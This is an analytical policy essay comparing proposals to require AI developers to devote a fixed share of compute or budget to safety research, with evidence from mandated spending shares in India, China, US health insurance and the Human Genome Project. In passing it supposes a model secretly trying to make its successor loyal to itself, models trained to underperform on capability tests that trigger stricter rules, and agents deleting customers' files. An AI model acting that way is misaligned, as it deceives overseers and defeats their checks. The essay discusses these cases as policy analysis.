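Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that training a model with more compute can make it more capable but is unlikely to make it honest or easy to supervise. Safety research therefore needs separate funding. The paper cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Bengio and colleagues thought more research might bring progress because few people had worked on many of the problems, but they did not know whether it would come in time. A developer without solutions would have to choose between releasing unsafe systems and falling behind less careful rivals.

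This argument supports spending much more on safety, but not any particular share. The only explanation given for one third is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if all research is either safety or capability research, one third for safety leaves two thirds for capability, and equal funding would require half. The developer imagined earlier, with a research budget of $10 billion, would have to raise safety spending from $880 million to about $3.3 billion to reach one third, or to $5 billion to reach half.

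The call also doesn't specify which costs belong in an AI research budget, over what period the third applies, or who would check it. Many kinds of work qualify, including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and research on reducing bias. To give safety a third of its research compute, the developer with the 100-unit ledger would have to move about 11 units under the broad definition and about 27 under the narrow one.

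Bengio and colleagues directed their proposal at both major technology companies and public funders. They suggested that governments could support safety research with grants, prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone develops it). They did not propose making the one-third share a legal requirement, but they wanted governments to set legal limits on risk and require developers to show, before taking dangerous steps, that their plans would stay within those limits.

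### A quarter of all compute

The AI Futures Project wrote its plan in under a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about slowing AI development. The group lists four options and calls its ideas tentative. It would start with the simplest option, then move to ones that could work better but are harder to run. It would use the second or the third, but not both.

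The table lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each of these options, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026).

| Option | Example | What a regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Compute minimums | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies classify compute, and the published research |
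| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk limit | Each company may run at most a 1% existential risk per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The second option leaves at most 5% of compute for capability research. The invented developer that gives 45 units to customers, 50 to capability research and 5 to safety would have to cut capability research by 90%, to 5 units, and increase safety research fivefold, to 25 units. Safety would then take 83% of its research compute. The 25% requirement is therefore much stricter than the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues propose, because it applies to all compute rather than to a research budget.

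The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at about 5% of compute, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability research. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum. The group also wants the government and companies to try out a minimum of 5% to 20% immediately.

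Anthropic may already be close to the starting level of 5%. The 6% of research compute it spent on safety during a week in July probably came to between 4% and 5% of all its compute. Meeting the minimum would have required little extra safety work that week, but publishing nearly all of its safety work would have been a big change.

A developer could evade the customer minimum by selling model access to a friendly company, having that company generate training data with it, and buying the data back. The developer would appear to be serving a customer while doing capability research. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

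### How publication replaces classification

If companies had to publish their safety research, auditors would not have to decide which projects qualify. They would mainly check that the results and code were published, and rely on companies' reluctance to share capability discoveries with competitors to deter them from counting capability work as safety research.

Suppose a company can choose between two projects that need the same amount of compute. One would produce a better training method, worth $30 million to the company if kept secret but only $5 million if rivals could use it too. The other would stop the company's agents from deleting customers' files, which would be worth $10 million whether or not rivals copied the fix. The company would choose the training method if it kept its results secret, but the safety project if it published them.

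The incentive is weaker for safety research that earns the company nothing. If the second project studied whether some future model might hide its aims, the company might value it at close to zero and still prefer the $5 million training method. It has to spend the compute on published work either way, so that expense gives it no reason to avoid the capability project. Publication therefore gives the least protection to long-term research, which commercial pressure already threatens most. It would still help outsiders notice blatant violations, since anyone could read a paper on improving a model's coding and ask why it counted towards the minimum.

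Publishing honest safety research also doesn't stop it from advancing capability. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% speeds up capability research as much as an extra 5% of compute would, doubling the effective amount of capability research from 5% to 10%. Foreign companies could use the published methods too, which is one reason the group doesn't recommend that the United States alone make all its AI research public.

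Compulsory publication could also make the safety research worse if companies kept their newest models and code out of it for fear of leaks. Results from older or simpler models might not carry over to the newest ones, as Wen and colleagues found when they tried an agent's method on Claude Sonnet 4.

To reduce this risk, the AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some kinds of code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was still published. These exceptions could preserve a lot of useful work. Chen and colleagues, for instance, published results from an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. But each redaction request requires an auditor to judge whether the hidden part would help a rival build a better model,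 and publication was supposed to avoid this kind of judgement.

The group considers another version about as good as this one. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check its purpose and estimate how much each company would gain by using any capability discoveries in its best models. A regulator would adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. This would protect research on confidential models, but auditors would have to classify projects after all. Under the published-research rule, a company without a strong safety team could also donate the compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety.

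### A minimum for safety or a maximum for capability research

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed a cap on capability research rather than a minimum for safety. From January 2027, developers would be allowed to use no more than 15% of their compute for capability research. They could use the rest to serve customers, do safety research or both.

The table shows how the invented developer might respond to each rule if it changed the activities it values most as little as possible.

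| Rule | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| At least 25% for safety | 25 | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| At most 15% for capability | 80 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 70 | 5 | 25 | 83% |

A safety minimum alone needn't slow AI development, because the company can take the compute from its customers. The company would have to slow capability research only if the minimum were higher than 50%, or if it weren't willing to give up so many customers. A maximum for capability research slows development directly but needn't produce any more safety research. In the table, the maximum nearly triples safety's share of research compute, from 9% to 25%, while the safety team does the same work as before.

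Dean and Larsen expect some of the compute freed by cutting capability research to go to safety. In their illustrative example, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of compute, while other research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to paying customers.

A safety minimum gives developers a reason to label capability research as safety research, while a capability maximum gives them a reason to label it as anything else, including customer service. A regulator who enforces only the maximum doesn't have to define safety, so the maximum is the simpler rule for slowing development. However, it can't guarantee that anyone uses the extra time well.

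Dean and Larsen estimate that their 15% limit would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), compare this limit with a rule that keeps new models out of AI research for some months. They find the compute limit about as good or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because the limit works immediately while the delay has longer-lasting effects. Evan Hubinger, who inspired the AI Futures Project's published-research minimum, now prefers blocking internal use of new models to moving compute.

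### What the law requires now

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating safety resources. Companies that sign it agree to give the people responsible for managing serious risks "appropriate" resources, including staff, money and computing power, but the code sets no ratio. A company that gives safety 3% of its compute could argue that this is appropriate for its models, and a regulator who disagreed would have to explain why, probably by citing the risks those models pose. The code is voluntary, although signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

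SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't set a share either, but it could help enforce one that a company chose for itself. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, so one that promised in its framework to give safety at least 10% of research compute could be fined for breaking that promise. The developer could avoid this by revising the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% had no such legal support.

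US Representatives Trahan and Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules similar to California's and New York's. Mowshowitz outlines the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, though he hadn't studied its full text. His outline includes safety frameworks, reports on models and incidents, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, but no minimum for safety spending. He also notes that the bill doesn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any set level. Anthropic has circulated a variation that Mowshowitz calls stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

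Amodei's November 2026 principles for legislation don't include a spending ratio. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they would require risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies and safety standards that companies must meet before advancing their models. They would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it will do safety and security research with models it considers safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such a wait may increase safety research by giving capability researchers less to do with the new model, but it doesn't require anyone to do more safety research.

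The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 has no legal force. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt internal controls and audits.

### Is a fixed share too crude?

Nobody derived the third or the 25% from evidence about how much safety research developers need, and Gan's model produces very different results when its assumptions change. The AI Futures Project presents its percentages as examples. It wants the government to measure the capability of companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and to adjust the minimums if progress is too fast or too slow. Laws often contain numbers, such as speed limits, that could reasonably have been somewhat different, and they still do some good.

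That is a reasonable defence of starting with some number, but adjusting it requires a way to tell whether it is working. Capability scores would show whether development had slowed, but no comparable score measures the quality of safety research. A regulator could therefore set the 70% for customers with more confidence than the 25% for safety.

A uniform share also affects companies differently. A young company with a strong research team but few customers couldn't sell 70% of its compute, and would have to leave chips idle or give its services away. A company that could do good safety research with few chips would have to devote the same share of its compute to it as a wasteful competitor. A law could exempt small companies, and donations to nonprofits would help those with little safety research of their own.

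The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in applying the same percentage to every frontier developer, because a government would find it hard to use such a rule to punish a company it disliked. If officials instead decided what was appropriate for each company, they could be stricter with their critics.

A constant share has a more serious problem with timing. The AI Futures Project finds that a constant limit on research compute adds most of its time early, while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and models can do more useful alignment research. Requiring companies to do research with older models would slow the later stage more.

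A minimum could instead rise with capability, or apply only after models reach a set score, as in an online forum proposal for a 25% minimum. Bengio and colleagues favour rules that tighten automatically at capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. But companies might train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a stricter rule. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research. It also warns that a government that waits for the milestone may then be afraid to act, or may still be arguing over whether AI has reached it when more dangerous models arrive.

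The best time for a slowdown may differ from the best time for safety spending. In Gan's baseline, developers should spend most heavily on safety early. A regulator could therefore set a high safety minimum from the start and tighten the limit on capability research later, which a single constant percentage would not allow.

### Who could impose it?

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already slow AI development with little preparation, although it accepts that some measures may need Congress's approval. A commenter on its post disagrees, arguing that no existing statute explicitly covers compute allocation, so the government would have to rely on broad powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. One is the Defense Production Act, which he describes as a tool for increasing factory output rather than restricting data centres. Another is a law on economic emergencies,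 which the Supreme Court recently read narrowly, ruling that it does not authorise tariffs.

The objection is strong, though the comment isn't a formal legal opinion. A company facing the loss of most of its research would have a strong reason to sue, and a judge could suspend the rule during the case. The commenter expects a new law and its regulations to take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even if Congress acted that quickly after a disaster, the new rule would still need auditors and a way to classify compute.

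The politics have become more favourable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have backed calls for an AI bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects whistleblower protection and incident reporting to attract broader support, and both would make a minimum safety share easier to enforce if one were adopted later.

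Companies could also agree on a minimum among themselves, and the AI Futures Project thinks a state might be able to impose one. A voluntary agreement could start sooner, but a company could withdraw its auditors' access just when the minimum became burdensome.

### Would a limit on risk be better?

The AI Futures Project itself prefers its fourth option, a legal limit on the risk each company may create. In its worked example, which Gan's model draws on, regulation reduces the risk of AI permanently taking control from 75% to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. The group calculates that if there are three leading companies, each could run a risk of roughly 1% per month.

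If all three ran exactly that risk for 18 months, the total would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The group calls this enormously high and notes that US aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If the companies slowed down to comply and took 30 months instead of 18, the same 1% would permit a total risk of about 60%. The regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew.

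The main reason to prefer a risk limit is that it rewards anything that makes a company safer. Suppose a developer catches its model secretly trying to make the next model loyal to itself. If the law only required the company to give safety 25% of its compute, it could legally keep running that model. Under a risk limit, it would have to withdraw the model or convince the assessors that the danger was under control. It would also have a reason to use safer but less efficient methods, to pay for more monitoring, or to agree with its rivals that they would all do so. And it could advance faster when it had good evidence that this was safe, which a fixed cap on capability research wouldn't allow.

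To estimate the risk, the AI Futures Project would give several outside groups the same access as employees and average their forecasts. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk at 0.5%, 1% and 4% per month. The average is 1.8%, so the company breaks the 1% limit. If the government dismissed the third assessor, the average would fall to 0.75% and the company would comply without having changed anything. It would be hard to tell later which assessor was right, because a company that avoids disaster for a month may have run a risk of either 0.5% or 4%.

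Companies would press assessors to give low estimates of risk, and a government could choose assessors who would favour its friends or punish its critics. The AI Futures Project thinks such corruption would be easier to expose under compute minimums, because a regulator who overlooked a violation would have to ignore the logs. Existing risk reports don't yet contain the numbers the scheme needs. For example, METR's study of frontier companies, which the AI Futures Project cites as a precedent, doesn't estimate risk quantitatively.

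In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. He also says that outside evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

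A risk limit can also conflict with a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, without any safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months even if the research gets all the compute, so the company would spend at least 17 months with no compute left to develop the model. If rivals force the company to finish within 30 months, it can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If the research is less productive, the regulator would have to accept more danger or more delay. A compute share limits neither danger nor delay, so companies can always comply with it, but the remaining risk depends on how much the research achieves.

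In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments first specify when automated AI research would be likely to pose severe risks. If companies reached that point, governments would give them incentives to shift resources from the most dangerous research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Governments would have to judge when the danger becomes severe, but they would not need to estimate each company's risk every month. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing development would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation.

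The AI Futures Project admits that its preferred scheme might neglect long-term alignment research. A company that has to keep next month's risk below 1% will pay for monitoring, but it gains little from a study that may help in three years. A modest minimum safety share could supplement the risk limit if it covered only long-term research. Auditors would have to check the purpose of the work, because publication alone wouldn't stop companies from choosing projects that would help sooner.

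## What happened when other fields fixed a spending share?

Fixed spending shares in other fields have usually raised real spending, though often by less than the reported figures suggest. After India set a minimum for company spending on social causes, some of the most generous companies cut back. Chinese firms that responded to a research tax cut relabelled about a quarter of the research spending they reported. American health insurers met a minimum for medical spending by paying out more rather than lowering their prices. The share of the Human Genome Project's budget set aside for ethical and social research has lasted more than 30 years, but critics doubt the research had much influence.

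### India: generous companies cut back

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above a certain size to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the last three years on social causes such as education, health and the environment. In the version that took effect in 2014, a company that fell short could avoid a penalty by explaining why. Ordinary business spending and spending meant to benefit the company's own employees didn't count toward the 2%.

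*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared companies that the law covered with smaller ones that it didn't. In the law's first year, the share of covered companies reporting any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Part of that rise may be better reporting, because most companies hadn't had to disclose such spending before and the study counted unreported spending as zero.

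The 100 largest companies already had to disclose it, so their figures are more reliable. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete data for 55 profitable ones.

| Companies | Average share of profit, year before the law | Average share, first year of the law | Total spending (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 that had spent less than 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1, then 22.6 |
| 10 that had spent 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4, then 13.0 |

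Together the 55 companies spent about 16% more than the year before, but the cuts by the ten generous companies offset 40% of the increase at the other 45.

Ten companies are a small sample, and a company that gives an unusually large amount one year often gives less the next, regardless of the law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2% of profit, when the typical company spent 1%. These companies raised their spending by 0.4 percentage points, whereas a return to typical levels would have lowered it. Many companies also spent almost exactly 2% in the law's first year, which a return to typical levels can't easily explain.

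The generous companies may have been spending to stand out. A company that gave 4% when its rivals gave nothing might have to give 8% to stand out as much once they all gave 2%, and could decide that this wasn't worth the money. The share set by law may also have become the normal amount to give.

AI developers could react in the same way, since a reputation for safety helps them attract staff, customers and political goodwill. Because there are only a few developers, one developer's cut could outweigh all the others' increases. Suppose three developers each have 100 units of research compute. Two give 3 units to safety and the third gives 12. If a 5% minimum led all three to give exactly 5 units, the total would fall from 18 units to 15. The risk is greatest with a low minimum, such as the 5% that the AI Futures Project would start with. If the minimum were one third, probably no developer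 would already be above it and able to cut back. A law could forbid developers to reduce their existing shares, but developers that expected such a law would have a reason to keep their shares low beforehand.

A large cut is less likely at AI developers, because they get more in return for safety work that improves their products than Indian companies seem to have gained from their social spending. Long-term research is an exception. When the Indian plan became public in August 2010, share prices of companies just above the law's profit threshold fell by about 3% relative to those just below it. Paying out 2% of profits would explain most of that fall, and the cost of committees and disclosure could explain the rest.

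Letting companies explain why they missed the target also weakened the law. Only about a third of the largest companies with usable data reached 2%, and nearly all the others gave an explanation, often that the rule was new or that they had lacked time to find worthy causes. An AI developer could as easily claim a shortage of good safety experiments.

India's three-year average would be a poor base for a fast-growing AI developer. If a developer's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, its average over the past three years would be about 24% of its current compute. A 10% minimum based on that average would require about 2.4% of current compute.

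### China: a quarter of the reported research was relabelled

China charges a lower rate of corporate income tax to firms that spend enough of their sales revenue on research and development and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates. From 2008 the lower rate was 15%, compared with the usual 25%. To qualify, large firms had to spend 3% of sales on research, medium-sized firms 4% and small firms 6%. The scheme was voluntary, but a firm with a taxable profit of 100 million yuan could save 10 million a year by qualifying.

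*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered just above the line for their own size group but not at the lines for other groups. Large foreign-owned firms began to cluster only after they lost their own low tax rates in 2008. The tax cut was therefore almost certainly the cause of the clustering. The paper estimates that by 2011 the tax cut had raised reported research by about 25% among large firms close enough to the line to respond.

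Chen and colleagues tested how much of this was real by using the fact that Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with items such as business travel and office equipment. If a firm relabels a million yuan of travel as research, its reported research rises by a million and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. When they plotted these other expenses against research spending, they found a sudden drop at each group's line. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the 3% they needed. They found no such drop at the lines set for other groups, and no sign that firms had understated their sales.

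The drop alone doesn't measure relabelling precisely, because the firms that chose to take part differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of doing research and the risk of relabelling, and fitted it to the data for large firms. On average, 24.2% of participating firms' reported research was relabelled spending. The share ranged from about 4% at firms near the low end to 42% at firms near the high end. Firms with few promising research projects relabelled the most.

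Real research still rose by about 16% at the typical participating firm, and the model links more research to higher productivity. A minimum safety share would also still do some good with a similar degree of relabelling. If a developer raised its reported share from an accurate 6% to 10%, and 24.2% of the new figure was relabelled, its real share would be 7.6%, well short of the target but about a quarter higher than before.

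Relabelling would probably be easier for AI developers than it was for Chinese firms. An auditor who found receipts for business travel could prove that the money wasn't spent on research, but training that makes a model both safer and more capable is harder to classify. Chinese firms also couldn't easily invent expenses, because the tax authority kept records of invoices between firms and their business partners. A developer's suppliers know how many chips it bought but have no record of which experiments it ran on them.

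The Chinese method depends on averages over thousands of firms, so it could not reveal a similar break in the data of five AI developers. But an auditor could use the same idea inside one company. If compute for safety rose by 4 units in a quarter, the auditor could see which other category fell by 4 and check whether the same people were running the same code under a new label. With so few developers, auditors could also examine each one closely. Chen and colleagues found that where relabelling is common, a tax cut with a threshold can stimulate research more cheaply than a credit for all research, because officials can concentrate their checks on fewer firms.

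Firms also relabel more when the reward is larger. In the study's simulations with a 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% increased the relabelled share of reported research by almost 10 percentage points. A minimum safety share that made a developer give up most of its capability research would create a much stronger temptation to relabel than one that made it give up a few units.

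### US health insurers: costs rose and prices didn't fall

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required US health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums from individual and small-group policies on medical claims, and at least 85% of premiums from large-group policies. The provision, titled "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage", requires insurers that fall short to refund the difference to their customers.

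*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) explains that such a rule can push costs up because an insurer below the minimum gains nothing by keeping claims down. Suppose an insurer with an 80% minimum collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims, so it has to refund $1. If it had negotiated less hard with hospitals and paid them $80, it would have owed no refund, kept the same $20, and spent less on negotiating.

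The researchers used accounts from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers whose ratio of claims to premiums had averaged below the minimum before the law with insurers that already complied. They adjusted for earlier differences in trend. In the market for individual policies, the insurers that had been below the minimum raised their ratio by 7.3 percentage points relative to the others, close to their average shortfall of about 8 points. They did this mainly by paying more in claims, about 7% more on average and 11% more by 2013. Premiums may have dipped in the first year, but the researchers found no clear change over the whole period. In the market for group policies, claims rose by an estimated 2%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

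Relabelling explains little of this increase; insurers did pay out more. They are allowed to count some programmes that improve care, such as efforts to prevent hospital readmissions, as medical spending, but these amounted to only about 1% of premiums.

It is less clear whether patients gained. Cicala and colleagues couldn't tell whether the insurers had negotiated worse prices with hospitals or offered better cover. Marone told the American Economic Association that in all likelihood some of the increase reduced what patients paid out of pocket.

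A developer that only just meets its minimum safety share would have a similar reason not to economise, because if its safety team saved chips, managers couldn't move them to capability research without breaking the rule. The team could use the saved chips for new experiments, as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers would surely have done. Waste is more likely where a safety team already has all the chips it can use well, and fast growth makes that problem worse. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a constant 10% share would require a developer's safety researchers to find uses for eight times as many chips within 18 months, whereas an insurer had to close its gap only once.

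Some evidence also suggests that insurers treated the minimum as a target. *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) followed about 2,000 insurance plans from 2011 to 2015. Plans below the minimum tended to raise their ratios, and plans above it tended to lower theirs, which increased their profits. Ordinary swings in medical costs could produce some of this pattern, since a cheaper year often follows an expensive one. Cicala and colleagues compared the whole spread of ratios before and after the law and saw very little movement above the minimum. The Indian data are therefore better evidence of cutting back, despite the tiny sample.

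Some insurers also misreported their figures. *Accounting-Based Regulation* (Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk, 2018) found that insurers consistently overestimated their claims when an accurate estimate would have triggered refunds. By its calculation, about 14% of insurers did this strategically, and customers lost hundreds of millions of dollars in refunds. The evidence was strongest for publicly traded insurers, so the duty to publish accurate accounts evidently didn't prevent misreporting. Anthropic's stock-market listing may not guarantee that it reports its safety share honestly either.

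Even so, the federal rule changed behaviour where weaker ones had not. Before 2011, 29 states had their own minimums, but regulators generally judged insurers by forecast costs rather than actual spending. In states with a minimum of at least 75% for individual policies, more than 40% of coverage in 2010 was in plans that fell short. The federal rule used each year's actual figures and automatically required insurers to refund any shortfall. The share of the individual market below 80% fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013. An AI law could copy this by measuring the compute developers actually used and requiring them to make up any shortfall in later safety work.

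### The Human Genome Project: secure money, uncertain influence

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 to map human genes, is the only one of the four cases where a research project reserved part of its own budget to study its dangers. James Watson, who led the American effort, promised the money in reply to a reporter's question at a press conference. The set-aside began at 3% of the research budget, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995), and Congress later required at least 5%.

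The ELSI research programme continued after the Human Genome Project ended. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports that the National Human Genome Research Institute set aside $23.53 million for the programme in the 2023 fiscal year, or 5% of what it spent on research outside its own laboratories. Few grants for research on a technology's social effects have been so secure. Because the minimum is a percentage, the programme also didn't have to argue for its share again each time the institute's budget grew.

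The money pays for research, training and shared resources in fields from genetics to history. The U.S. Department of Energy was the other federal agency in the project. Its *HGP Research Area* lists the goals for 1998 to 2003, which included studying how genetic information would affect health care, how people would use it outside medicine, and how race, ethnicity and income shape its use and interpretation.

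Critics accepted that the programme produced research but doubted that it changed the genome project or public policy. *Society's Choices* titles its chapter on the programme "A Missed Opportunity?" NIH and DOE's *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, from an evaluation that began in 1996, recommended that a separate federal advisory committee formulate policy on genetics. That committee would be in the office of the US health secretary, much closer than a grants programme to people who could act on its advice. Dolan, Lee and Cho later asked whether science policy in the public interest can exist at all within a set-aside from the institute's budget. Researchers who depend on an institute for money may hesitate to recommend that it slow down.

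Others saw more influence. Hoke, in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*, reported that decision-makers were paying the programme more attention as genetics became more politically relevant. This case is weaker evidence than the three statistical studies because it rests entirely on observers' judgements, and there is no otherwise identical project without ethics money to compare it with.

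The programme did avoid the worst problems with relabelling. It awarded grants to outside researchers, and gene sequencing is hard to pass off as a study of employer discrimination. A developer could get some of the same protection by donating compute to independent safety researchers, as the AI Futures Project would allow. But those researchers may need access to the developer's newest models and code, whereas most research on genome ethics could be done without secret data.

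Technical safety researchers may also find it easier to get their findings used. If they find a way to stop a model from misbehaving, they can give it to colleagues who train the next one, as happened with Anthropic's work on blackmail, whereas a scholar who finds that employers could misuse genetic tests has to persuade lawmakers to act. Safety researchers are more likely to face the genome programme's difficulty when they conclude that the company should delay a release. A minimum share would provide the resources for the tests behind that advice, but managers could still overrule it.
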